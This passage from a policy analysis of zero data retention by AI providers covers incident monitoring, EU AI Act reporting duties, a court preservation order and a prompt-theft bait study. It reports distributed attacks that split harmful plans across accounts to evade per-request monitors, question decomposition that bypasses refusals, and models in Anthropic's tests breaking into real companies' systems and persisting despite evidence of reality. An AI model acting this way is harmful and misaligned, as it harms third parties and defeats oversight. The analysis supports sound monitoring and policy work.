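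To find the rest, the provider needs something that connects the accounts, such as payment details or network addresses, neither of which is content. But Anthropic also found that people running covert political campaigns hid their location and moved between accounts, so these links can fail. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, assume that the provider can follow each user under a stable identifier, but acknowledge that attackers may try to escape by changing accounts.

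The remaining option is to compare the content of requests from different accounts. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* describes one way to do this. An ordinary monitor gives each request a suspicion score between 0 and 1. Another model converts the request into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. The system uses the embedding to group the request with similar earlier ones from any account, and it keeps the most suspicious requests in each group. Once enough high scores have built up in a group, a language model reads those requests together and decides whether they belong to one attack.

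The researchers tested the system on a distributed attack they had built. A weaker model held the overall plan and gave disguised pieces of it to a stronger model that could not see the whole. The weaker model solved none of a set of hard hacking exercises alone, but it solved between 37% and 40% of them in this arrangement. An ordinary monitor caught nearly all attacks that stayed within one conversation, but only about 20% of the distributed ones. The grouped monitor caught distributed attacks about 30% earlier and added negligible delay to about 99% of traffic. Its advantage shrank as the researchers added more harmless traffic, which is a concern for a provider that handles hundreds of millions of requests a day.

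This design falls between keeping scores and keeping content. The scores and the grouping could work without stored text. But the grouping relies on embeddings, which have to carry information about what the text means, so a cautious law firm might well regard them as a form of its data. The last step, in which a model reads several suspicious requests side by side, needs the requests themselves. A provider could store only the most suspicious requests, but it would still be storing some customers' text.

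Misuse of a stolen key is hard to distinguish from random variation in the owner's traffic. A company that sends 10,000 harmless requests a day gets about 200 flags, and that number typically varies by about 14. A thief who adds 100 requests raises the total to about 220, which the company would reach by chance roughly one day in twelve. The activist in Anthropic's September report deliberately mixed their own traffic with the key owners' traffic.

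A stolen key may still show up in metadata if the thief works from a new place or at unusual hours. The text of the requests is a better guide, since a bank, for example, has little reason to ask how to get into a retailer's network. The customer may be best placed to detect the theft, because it can check the provider's list of requests for any that its software never sent, provided it kept its own log. This comparison needs times and request numbers but not prompts.

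Attacks made of harmless-looking steps are the hardest to detect, because the scores contain no trace of the attack and storing them for longer does not help. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* reports an example from Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy. In one conversation, someone asks about a weakness in a company's software. In another, the same person asks about remote access and which security tools can detect it. Either conversation could be ordinary research, but together they suggest preparation for a break-in, and only a system that can read both would detect this.

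Brown and Sabbaghi's team measured how much an attacker can gain by splitting a dangerous question across requests. They wrote 50 difficult and dangerous multiple-choice questions about biology, which well-guarded models usually refuse to answer. GPT-5 answered 1.3% correctly when asked directly. When a small, unguarded model broke each question into innocent-looking parts, sent them to GPT-5 and combined the answers, the figure rose to 50.6%. For OpenAI's o3 it rose from 31% to 69%. Answering exam questions is much easier than building a weapon, and GPT-5 is no longer a leading model, but the experiment shows that refusing dangerous questions gives limited protection when the parts of a question look safe.

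Brown and colleagues also cite a real case from January 2025, when a man blew up a vehicle outside a Las Vegas hotel and one person died. He had asked ChatGPT about explosive targets, the speed of certain ammunition and whether fireworks were legal in Arizona, but he never asked how to build a bomb. A classifier might have given the question about explosive targets a moderate score, but a reviewer would learn nothing from the fireworks question without seeing the others.

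OpenAI also gives the example of an agent that keeps working after its user has told it to stop. The need for stored content is less clear here, because software usually resends the earlier turns, so a single request may include both the order to stop and the agent's next action. A check of that request would fail if the software had trimmed the order from the conversation, or if the user had given the order to a different agent.

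### Break-ins during Anthropic's own tests

On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. The incidents, described in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), involved no customers. They happened while Anthropic was testing its models' hacking skills in environments run by an outside partner, Irregular. The models ran without the classifiers and monitoring that Anthropic applies to its public products.

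In each test, the model had to find a piece of secret information on a fictional network. The prompt stated that the model had no internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular. In four runs of one test, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public software library. The package stayed there for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One of them belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from it to get further into that company's systems. An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

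Anthropic found the incidents only because another company had reported a similar one. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped from a test environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two days later Anthropic began searching the stored records of 141,006 test runs, and by the next day it had identified all three incidents. It reached two of the three victims before publishing, and neither had noticed anything.

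The earliest of the incidents dated from April. In a letter to Anthropic, the office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, pointed out that it had gone undetected for about three months and that nothing suggested the company's own systems would ever have caught it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) largely concedes the point. Although the company monitored some high-risk tests more closely, it had generally run automated reviews after the fact on only a sample of test records, so most of the evidence it held went unreviewed.

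In August, while preparing records for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, Anthropic found runs that its first search, in July, had overlooked. They included a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million records. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The wider search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

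Anthropic also used stored text to revise its explanation of the incidents. In July it had described them as mainly operational failures, because the models had said they believed they were in a simulation. Later its researchers restarted the models from points within the recorded runs and altered the evidence they saw. Mythos 5 mostly continued its attack even when the changes made it more obvious that it might be acting in the real world, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the behaviour to biased reasoning and recklessness. It could not have run these experiments with only scores or usage figures, because they start from the exact text the model had seen.

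The incidents are only weak evidence that single-request checks fail. Anthropic tested its safeguards against the records and found that the classifiers on Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three of the July incidents. New monitors that review a model's written reasoning after the event had more to read, but would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because they also accepted the model's argument that it was in a simulation.

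For zero-retention traffic, the lesson is more about discovering and explaining incidents than preventing them. Tests of hacking skills without safeguards are weak evidence of how often a customer's agent would do something similar, and Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. But if a customer's agent did break into another company's systems and the classifiers missed it, the provider would have no records to search when a warning came from elsewhere. Keeping records for 30 days would often not be enough either. Anthropic started looking on 23 July, by which time an unflagged record from April would have been gone for weeks, and one from January for months. The victims had not noticed the intrusions either, so in a similar case the customer's logs would probably be the only remaining evidence, and the customer would need a reason to check them.

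## What the EU Code of Practice expects a provider to know

The EU's AI Act requires companies that provide the most capable AI models to track serious incidents and report them, and the Code of Practice sets out a way to comply. Neither the Act nor the Code's commitments mention zero retention, so whether a provider can meet the requirement while storing nothing for some customers is a matter of interpretation.

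### The duty in Article 55

Article 55(1) of the AI Act covers providers of systemic-risk models, which are general-purpose models with capabilities at or near the frontier. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 floating point operations (single steps of arithmetic). The provider of such a model must:

- (a) evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave);
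- (b) assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level that may come from developing, releasing or using the model;
- (c) keep track of, document and report relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures, without undue delay;
- (d) give the model and its physical infrastructure adequate protection against cyberattack.

Reports under point (c) go to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, and where appropriate to national authorities. Point (c) also requires a provider to keep track of incidents and document them, so the provider needs some way of finding out about them. But Article 55 sets no retention period and does not specify which records a provider needs.

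Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Cyberattacks are not on the list. If attackers use a model to steal a retailer's customer records, the theft counts only if it also causes one of the listed harms, such as a breach of data protection law.

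The European Commission, in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, describes the Code as a voluntary tool that providers can use to show compliance. Only its Safety and Security chapter concerns Article 55. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, the independent experts who led the drafting, state in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* that following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance, so a provider could in theory keep every commitment and still breach the Act. They assumed that the Safety and Security chapter would apply to only about 5 to 15 providers, according to their statement in *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online edition of the text from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk.

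### Monitoring after release

Measure 3.5 of the chapter covers post-market monitoring, which runs from a model's release until the provider withdraws it. The monitoring is mainly meant to show whether the model's systemic risks might no longer be acceptable under the provider's own criteria, and whether the provider should update the safety report it gives the AI Office. Signatories also promise their "best efforts" to gather information that helps them forecast when they will have a model in a higher risk tier.

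Every signatory has to consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; hacking; and harmful manipulation. Signatories promise to gather information about what the model can do, how it tends to behave and what effects it has. If they offer products built on their own model, they also promise to monitor the model inside those products. This makes zero retention harder to justify for Claude Code, which is Anthropic's product, than for a bank's own software.

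Signatories also promise to take into account a list of eleven example methods. Most of them do not depend on customers' prompts.

| Example method in Measure 3.5 | Possible without storing customers' text? |
| --- | --- |
| Collecting feedback from end users | Yes |
| Reporting channels, which may be anonymous | Yes |
| Forms for reporting incidents | Yes |
| Bug bounties (payments to people who find flaws) | Yes |
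| Community-run evaluations and public leaderboards | Yes |
| Frequent dialogue with affected groups | Yes |
| Watching software repositories, known malware, public forums and social media for patterns of use | Yes |
| Supporting outside scientific study of the model | Yes, unless the study needs real conversations |
| "Privacy-preserving logging and metadata analysis" of inputs and outputs | The metadata part, yes; logging, only on a narrow reading |
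| Collecting information about breaches of use restrictions and the incidents that follow | Partly |
| Monitoring what outsiders cannot see, such as hidden reasoning | Only as the model answers, or in the provider's own tests |

The item on logging is the most relevant to zero retention, but it is ambiguous. Its examples are watermarks, metadata and other techniques for establishing provenance, meaning where a text came from. A watermark, which is a hidden pattern in a model's output, could show that a phishing email found on a victim's computer came from a particular model, but not who asked for the email or what else they asked. On a narrow reading, the item is about tracing outputs found in the world, which a provider could do without storing prompts.

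On a broader reading, logging has its usual engineering meaning of keeping a record of the text, and "privacy-preserving" describes how the provider protects that record, for instance by encrypting it, removing names or deleting it after a short time. This reading seems somewhat better, because the item covers inputs as well as outputs and a watermark reveals nothing about a prompt. However, the Code gives the item only as an example.

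Classifier flags give the provider part of the information about breaches of use restrictions, but they do not show whether a breach harmed anyone. To learn that, the provider needs to see the text or hear from the customer or a victim.

Some providers do not show customers the full reasoning that a model writes before it answers, so a customer's own log would normally lack a readable copy. If the provider also deletes the reasoning, someone investigating a case like EchoLeak, the Copilot vulnerability, would lose the best evidence.

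Under Measure 3.5, providers also commit to giving independent outside evaluators free access to their most capable released models, to the models' reasoning where it is available, and to the versions with the fewest safeguards. These evaluators can test what a model could do, but their tests don't show what a particular customer's agent did.

### How incidents come to light and what the report contains

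Commitment 9 sets out a procedure for meeting the duty in Article 55(1)(c). To identify incidents, signatories consider the methods in Measure 3.5 and review outside sources such as police and media reports, social media posts, research papers and incident databases. They also make it easier for users, customers and others to report incidents by telling them about the available channels. Much of this relies on someone other than the provider noticing an incident.

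A complete incident report covers nine things, to the best of the provider's knowledge:

1. when the incident began and ended, at least approximately;
2. the harm and who suffered it;
3. the chain of events that led to it;
4. which model was involved;
5. the available material on the model's involvement;
6. what the provider has done or intends to do in response;
7. what it recommends that the authorities do;
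8. a root cause analysis, which describes the model's outputs that led to the incident and the factors behind them, including the inputs and any safeguards that failed;
9. any connected patterns from post-market monitoring, such as data on near misses.

The initial report needs only the first seven items, so the provider can file it without the prompts. The provider may have little to say about the chain of events, however. The deadline for the report depends on the harm.

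| What the model's involvement led to | Deadline for the initial report |
| --- | --- |
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and cyberattacks | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

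The same deadlines apply if the provider only suspects with reasonable likelihood that its model caused the harm. They run from when the provider becomes aware that its model was involved, which may be long after the event. Suppose an intruder uses an AI agent to shut down a power grid on 1 March. The agent's provider reads about the blackout the next day but has no reason to connect it with its model. On 20 March the police find one of the provider's API keys among the intruder's files and tell the company. The initial report is due by 22 March. If the provider had stored its traffic, it could have searched for the grid operator's name on 2 March, found the intruder's requests and owed a report by 4 March. A provider that keeps fewer records may therefore have a later deadline, because it learns of its model's involvement later.

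The provider sends an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved. Resolution means that the provider has taken steps to put right the harm where possible and to assess and reduce the related risks. The final report, with the root cause analysis, is due within 60 days of resolution. A provider that can't work out what its model did could find it hard to show that it has assessed the risks, and might have to keep sending updates.

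Signatories keep documentation of the relevant information they gather under Commitment 9 for at least five years from the date of the incident or the documentation, whichever is later. This period should apply to any exchange that becomes part of an incident file, but signatories do not have to store ordinary traffic that long. Anthropic's contract allows it to keep flagged exchanges for up to two years, so its staff would need to move the relevant ones into the incident file within that time.

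The five-day category for cybersecurity breaches includes breaches outside the Act's list of harms, but the chapter's glossary gives the Act's definitions priority where they conflict with the chapter's. A signatory could therefore argue that a hack with no death, disruption or other listed harm is not a serious incident. A provider that has not signed the Code could argue this more easily.

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both signed in 2025, also require developers of the most capable models to report incidents, but they cover a narrower range of harms. Under SB 53, a developer has 15 days from discovering a "critical safety incident" to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services, and 24 hours to alert an authority if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. These incidents include death or injury after theft of a model's weights or loss of control over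 a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk (roughly, more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage). They also include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if this materially raises catastrophic risk. New York's law, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, gives developers 72 hours after they determine that an incident has occurred. The data thefts in Anthropic's two espionage cases would probably fall outside SB 53 but within the five-day category in the EU's Code. As in the EU, the main deadlines depend on what the developer knows, and neither state requires developers to store customers' prompts.

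### The argument that zero retention fits the Code

The argument for compatibility has five premises:

1. No commitment obliges a provider to store customers' prompts or answers. Logging is one example in a list that signatories promise only to take into account.
2. Monitoring has to be "appropriate" and proportionate to the risk, so a provider may choose other methods.
3. A provider with zero-retention customers still has other sources of information, such as classifier results, usage records, news reports and complaints from victims.
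4. A provider reports to the best of its knowledge and can state in the report what it does not have.
5. The Code preserves duties of confidentiality.

### The argument that it does not

The opposing argument has four premises:

1. Article 55(1)(c) obliges a provider to keep track of incidents and document them, and not merely to pass on what it happens to hear.
2. A provider cannot do this only after the event. In recital (j) of the chapter, signatories accept that relevant information may be "lost, overwritten, or fragmented" by the time they learn of an incident, and that they need processes to document it beforehand.
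3. The root cause analysis has to describe the outputs that led to the incident and the inputs behind them. Under zero retention, the provider no longer has either.
4. A zero-retention contract is a commercial promise, not a legal duty of secrecy. Recital (d) preserves confidentiality obligations only "to the extent required by Union law", and EU law does not generally require providers to offer such contracts.

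### How well the two arguments hold up

The European Commission's report *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets another part of the chapter, on who within a company is responsible for managing risk. It starts with the ordinary meaning of the words, then considers the surrounding text and the purpose. It also applies two general principles of EU law, proportionality and *effet utile* (the principle that a rule should be read so that it has practical effect). The same methods can help to test both arguments.

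The ordinary meaning favours zero retention. Where the drafters wanted providers to keep or hand over text, they wrote that down. For example, a model's safety report has to include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, but the Code has no similar commitment for customers' conversations. Signatories still promise to take the example methods into account, though, and under Measure 10.1 they keep track of the key decisions in their risk management so that they can show them to the AI Office. A provider that sells zero retention should therefore be able to explain why it thinks it can monitor the model well enough without logs, and not just cite customer demand.

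The word "appropriate" gives providers less leeway than it seems to. The glossary defines it as "suitable and necessary" for assessing or mitigating systemic risk. In recital (a), signatories accept that appropriate measures will often have to match at least the state of the art, unless a simpler method can conclusively rule out the risk. During 2026, both Anthropic and OpenAI developed ways to look for patterns across requests from customers who refuse ordinary storage. As these methods become established, it will get harder to argue that checking each request on its own is appropriate for the most capable models, though it may remain proportionate for weaker models for years.

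Whether other sources are enough depends on the harm. Everyone notices a blackout, though news reports will seldom identify an AI model as a cause. Even the victim may not notice data theft, as happened when Anthropic's models broke into outside companies during tests.

In one recent case, outside researchers exposed an incident without the provider's records, but what the AI agents involved were trying to do remained in dispute. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reported in September 2026 that independent security researchers had revealed that OpenAI's agents targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May. The researchers said the agents tried to exploit a recently discovered flaw. OpenAI replied that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm the claim about the flaw. The agents were OpenAI's own, so a customer's retention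 terms did not cause the dispute.

The allowance for a provider's limited knowledge only weakly supports zero retention, because it concerns what goes into a report. If it also excused a provider for having no records, a company could reduce its duties by choosing to know less, and Article 55(1)(c) would lose much of its practical effect. Under Measure 9.2, providers list as missing any information they do not "yet" have, which suggests that they should keep looking for it.

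Recital (j) is the best evidence against zero retention, but it is weaker than its wording suggests. A recital guides interpretation but does not create a duty by itself. The "relevant information" could consist of request numbers, account identifiers, model versions and classifier scores, which a provider can keep without storing any text. A strict reading would also rule out a 30-day log, which would have expired before Anthropic found the earliest break-in from its tests. If the recital required providers to have the text whenever an incident came to light, they would have to store all traffic indefinitely, and nothing in Commitment 9 suggests they must. Some loss of information must therefore be acceptable, though how much is disputed.

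The root cause analysis is a more serious problem, because a provider usually cannot explain an agent's actions without knowing what the agent read. But the provider does not need to hold the text itself if the customer has a log of it. In recital (e), signatories recognise that working with the companies that build on their models may involve agreements to share information, with protection for sensitive material. Since a customer is otherwise free to keep no log, a provider could make zero retention conditional on the customer keeping one and preserving it after an incident.

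When Claude runs on Amazon's cloud platform, Bedrock, Amazon holds any stored text, but the duty under Article 55 falls on Anthropic as the model's provider. Anthropic would therefore need Amazon's help to explain an incident.

Opponents of zero retention are right that a confidentiality contract does not override a legal duty, so the provider cannot use one as a defence for breaching that duty. But this does not show that the provider had a duty to store the text. Under EU data protection law, a company that processes personal data on a customer's behalf must follow the customer's instructions unless EU or national law requires otherwise. The provider can therefore keep records against the customer's instructions if Article 55 requires them, but it has much weaker grounds if only the voluntary Code calls for them. It has to decide what Article 55 requires before it can settle the privacy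 question.

Zero retention looks compatible with the Code for less capable models, provided that the company keeps classifier results and metadata and has working channels for reports. It is much harder to defend for a company's most capable models if the company keeps only single-request results and has no agreed way to obtain the customer's logs. The Code's text is ambiguous, so this is a judgement, and the AI Office could reasonably be stricter or more lenient.

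### Who has signed, and what the Commission can enforce

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI are among the 21 companies on the European Commission's list of signatories. xAI has signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, providers that do not sign have to demonstrate compliance by other means. The Commission has said that its enforcement for signatories will focus on whether they keep to the Code. The meaning of Measure 3.5 and Commitment 9 therefore has practical consequences for the main sellers of zero retention.

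The duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), its evaluators can ask for access to a model's source code, its weights and the infrastructure that runs it. They cannot use this access to recover prompts that the provider never stored. In urgent cases the Commission can keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings. It must give a provider at least 21 days to respond to its preliminary findings before imposing a fine.

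The regulation also lets the Commission require a provider to switch off any logging that could record the Commission's own access to a model, as far as this is necessary to protect an evaluation. This provision resembles zero retention. It means EU rules already accept that confidentiality can justify not keeping logs, though a regulator testing a model poses far less risk than an unknown customer.

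The Commission has few people to do this work. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported 36 staff in the Commission's evaluation unit. The experts who drafted the Safety and Security chapter had called for the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people.

The AI Office began enforcement on 24 August 2026 by sending its first formal requests for information, and providers of systemic-risk models received additional questions about Article 55, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler's firm represents AI providers in the EU and so has seen the process from their side. In October Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said the requests covered "monitoring how models are used". Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, relayed a report by the journalist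 Luca Bertuzzi that OpenAI and Anthropic had received such requests because the AI Office found the documents they had voluntarily supplied to be insufficient.

Bertuzzi described those two cases, which concern the break-ins by the companies' own agents, as the first test of the Act's limits. Some lawyers argue that the Act does not cover internal testing because it exempts research. That argument would not help a provider whose customer's agent caused harm, because the customer would be using a model already on the market.

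It is still unclear how serious an incident has to be before a provider must report it. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face break-in to the AI Office but filed no formal report on RubyGems, as a Commission spokesperson confirmed to Euractiv. Since the Hugging Face break-in seems to be the most serious of OpenAI's known incidents, the company may be reading the duty narrowly. Bastians and Herbosch argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (2026) that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but future ones may not be.

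The AI Office has given little guidance on these points. A February 2026 newsletter, *GPAI Signatory Taskforce*, listed guidelines on serious incident reporting among those due that year. The Commission had consulted on a draft in late 2025, but that draft covered the separate reporting duty for high-risk AI systems under Article 73 and would settle few questions about models.

The closest the AI Office has come to guidance on logging was at a meeting with signatories on 17 July 2026. According to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*, the Office's staff explained how analysing a model's use after release can support post-market monitoring and supplement pre-release tests. This suggests that the Office thinks providers should draw on evidence from real usage. CADE's summary does not mention how long providers should keep usage data,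 or what they should do about customers whose prompts they have promised not to store.

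## What stored prompts can expose: a court order and a study with bait data

The more text a provider keeps to track incidents, the more others can steal or demand. In 2025 a US court stopped OpenAI from deleting its customers' conversations. In November 2026 a security company reported that outsiders had been reading prompts at several AI services, in some cases despite zero-retention settings.

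### The order that stopped OpenAI deleting

The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023, accusing it of using the newspaper's articles without permission to train models that could reproduce them. The newspaper wanted ChatGPT's answers as evidence, and argued that people who used ChatGPT to get around its paywall might be especially likely to delete their conversations. On 13 May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang, of the federal court in Manhattan, ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise delete, even where a user had asked for the deletion or a privacy law required it.

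According to OpenAI's public explanation, the order covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT, and business customers who used the API without a zero-retention agreement. It did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise, which Judge Wang excluded at a hearing on 27 May, or the version for universities. API customers with zero retention were unaffected because OpenAI had no stored text to preserve.

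The order turned a fixed storage period into an open-ended one. If a company on OpenAI's default API terms sent a prompt on 20 April 2025, OpenAI would normally have deleted the prompt and its answer by 20 May. Under the order, it had to keep the answer until the court decided otherwise, even though the company had no part in the lawsuit. When a ChatGPT user asked to join the case to protect private conversations, Judge Wang refused.

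OpenAI objected that the order conflicted with its promises to users, but District Judge Sidney Stein rejected the objection in June. The duty to preserve new data ended on 26 September 2025, after about four and a half months, and Judge Wang lifted the order in October with both sides' agreement. OpenAI could then return to its usual deletion schedule, but it had to keep the data it had already saved and data from accounts that the news organisations had flagged. OpenAI said it held the saved data in a separate, secure system that only a small, audited legal and security team could access.

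In a later dispute in the same case, Judge Wang ordered OpenAI in November 2025 to hand over 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, and Judge Stein upheld the order in January 2026. The conversations came from consumer accounts and dated from December 2022 to November 2024, so they were not the data OpenAI had saved under the preservation order. They included no API customers' prompts. The harm to businesses was therefore that OpenAI kept their data much longer than promised, not that the newspaper's lawyers read it.

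Zero retention protected its customers because there was nothing to preserve, not because it gave them legal immunity. In *Columbia Pictures v. Bunnell* (2007), a federal court in California ordered the operators of a file-sharing search site to preserve and hand over log data that existed only in their server's memory. A court could in principle issue a similar order to an AI provider, although the order in the Times case did not go that far.

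### How Dragos baited two million prompts

Dragos, an industrial cybersecurity company, studied the theft of prompts. From July to November 2026, its researchers sent about two million prompts to widely used AI services and watched for anyone using the information in them. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026), by the company's chief research officer, HD Moore, reports three breached providers, stolen prompts and ignored zero-retention settings.

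Most of the services in the study were inference providers or routers, not model developers like Anthropic or OpenAI. Inference providers often run models that others have developed. Routers pass a customer's request to one of many inference providers. OpenRouter is a large router.

Each prompt contained secrets that the researchers had invented for that prompt alone. KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers* gives the fullest account of the method. Some of the bait was working keys to empty AWS accounts, and AWS recorded every attempt to use the keys. Other bait included web links and server names that no legitimate system had reason to visit. Some prompts also contained passwords for the researchers' own test servers.

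Each secret appeared in only one prompt, so any use of it showed which prompt had leaked. The researchers could then look up the provider, model, router and privacy setting for that request. To trace the routes that requests took, they included in each one a link to an image on a Dragos server, which recorded the address of any system that fetched the image and the time. They also sent deliberately faulty requests, because each router along the way wrapped its own error message around the one it had received. Of about 2,000 routes, several hundred included a system that Dragos could not identify.

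### What the bait caught

The earliest of the three breaches began in mid-July, and none of the providers knew about theirs until Dragos told them. In the largest, an attacker stole every request that Dragos sent to one provider during a few short windows in late October, including a couple of hundred AWS keys. The provider had rejected some of these requests before any model ran. Dragos inferred from the pattern that the attacker was copying requests as they arrived, but this has not been confirmed. If Dragos is right, zero retention would not have prevented the theft, because deleting a request after answering it cannot protect text that has already been copied.

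In the other two breaches, some of the stolen requests carried a zero-retention flag. Such a flag works only if the provider that receives the request honors it. OpenRouter says its own setting sends prompts only to providers that do not store data, so a flagged request should reach only a provider that has promised not to store it. Dragos has not named the three companies, which it calls hosting providers, so outsiders cannot check what each had promised.

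The attackers wanted the keys more than the conversations. They tested some of the keys within hours, searched the AWS accounts for more credentials, and tried to switch on AI models in Amazon Bedrock and create new Bedrock keys. If the accounts had belonged to a real company, it would have been paying for the attackers' AI use. Providers store prompts to detect stolen accounts, but if the prompts themselves are stolen, attackers can use the keys in them to break into accounts.

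On one marketplace, which sends each request to the cheapest seller, some sellers collected prompts without a break-in by offering low prices and switching on logging. According to The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026), a person using a Mac on a home connection in France took passwords from two prompts and manually tried to log in. One of the planted keys that this person tested had reached the marketplace through a router that forwarded some of its traffic there without warning customers. The router's operator later told Dragos that the forwarding had stopped.

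Dragos also found that an unnamed Chinese model developer had fetched links from more than half of the prompts sent to its models, including about two-thirds of those marked zero retention or "no data collection". The developer also fetched links from prompts sent to US companies that resell its models, so customers who thought they were dealing with an American host were also sending text to the developer.

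A visit to a link is weaker evidence than a login with a stolen key, because an automated system might open a link while processing the request and keep nothing. But one of the links appeared in a chat on Feishu, a Chinese workplace app, 24 days after Dragos sent the prompt, and six devices in Beijing and Shanghai opened it within two minutes. Dragos had given the provider only the first eight characters of the link, so whoever posted it must have had access to a stored copy of at least the full link. Dragos believes it was a copy of the whole prompt.

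### What the companies admitted

On 22 November OpenRouter removed three providers from its service and withdrew zero-retention status from 125 endpoints (an endpoint is one provider's access point for one model). It did so partly as a precaution, according to OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026), and it now requires a provider to pass checks before it restores the status. It has not named the three providers. Neither OpenRouter nor Dragos has said whether they are the three that Dragos found (Cornelißen, *Dragos*, 2026).

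Several companies have since explained what happened on their own systems. The table also includes Fireworks AI, which disclosed two October break-ins separately from the Dragos study.

| Company | Role | How customers' text got out | Had the company stored it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Together AI | Runs other developers' models | An AI coding agent published an access token, and an intruder used it to download saved prompts | Yes, as samples for software testing |
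| Phala | Runs other developers' models | An attacker took over a server that lacked its full protections and could read requests during processing | Not necessarily |
| Novita | Runs other developers' models | A routing fault sent some requests to the developer MiniMax, against customers' settings | Unclear; outsiders may have stored it |
| Fireworks AI | Runs other developers' models | Attackers broke in and took datasets, including chats from customers of Notion, a maker of workplace software | Yes, despite promising Notion zero retention |
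| MiniMax | Develops its own models | Its security monitoring copied links out of requests and opened some of them | Yes, but by its account only links and network addresses |

The Together AI case is the clearest example of stored prompts being stolen. The company's engineers had sampled requests to three models on a few days in June and July and saved the samples in a private repository. *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the stolen samples included five decoy credentials planted by researchers. A rule that limited only abuse monitoring logs would not have covered these samples.

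The Fireworks case shows that a customer may not know whether a zero-retention promise is being kept. Cornelißen (2026), in *Notion-AI-Chats beim Fireworks-Angriff erbeutet*, reports that Fireworks had promised Notion by contract not to retain data, and that Notion discovered the retention only when it investigated the breach. According to Notion's *Fireworks AI incident* (2026), Fireworks said on 2 November that the attackers had taken only artificial test data. On 6 November it said that they might have reached customer data, and on 8 November it confirmed which data they had taken. Notion told its affected customers the next day. Fewer than 1% of its workspaces were involved, and most of the chats had no label linking them to a person or company.

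*Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026) relays MiniMax's notice of 24 November, which states that a security system had extracted links from forwarded requests, including some marked zero retention, and saved them in its security logs. MiniMax has switched the system off on the routes it has confirmed and deleted the recorded links. It presents this as a security measure, not an attempt to read customers' work, but a link can itself be confidential, since anyone who has the private link to a shared document may be able to open it. A monitoring system that keeps only a small part of each prompt can therefore still keep the most sensitive part.

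### Limits of the study

The method detects theft only if the thief uses the bait. An attacker who read a company's prompts for its business plans and ignored the AWS keys would go undetected, so providers where no bait was used may still have leaked prompts. The study also does not measure how often providers leak ordinary prompts. A prompt containing a password is more attractive to a thief than a request to summarise a meeting, and Dragos's total of two million prompts covers many services, models and settings.

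Outsiders also cannot fully check the three main findings because Dragos has not named the providers. Dragos sells security services, so it has a commercial reason to draw attention to the problem. But the public admissions by Together AI, Phala and Novita, and MiniMax's own notice, make the general finding much more credible than Dragos's word alone would.

The study is weaker evidence about Anthropic and OpenAI than about the companies that resell access to models. The most serious cases involved hosts, routers and anonymous sellers, some of which had poor security. *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* reports Moore's advice to deal directly with the service's provider where possible, because every extra company on the route can read the whole prompt and answer. But the study found that one large US provider returned to a secret link more than two months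 after a single request to its search service.

Bait can also help detect breaches, since it revealed some that three providers had missed on their own systems. A bank could put fake keys in some of its prompts and treat any use of them as a sign of a breach, without asking its provider to store anything. This would catch someone who read the bank's prompts and tried the keys. It would not catch a thief who used the bank's API key to send their own prompts, or an AI agent that misbehaved.

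### What a customer stands to lose

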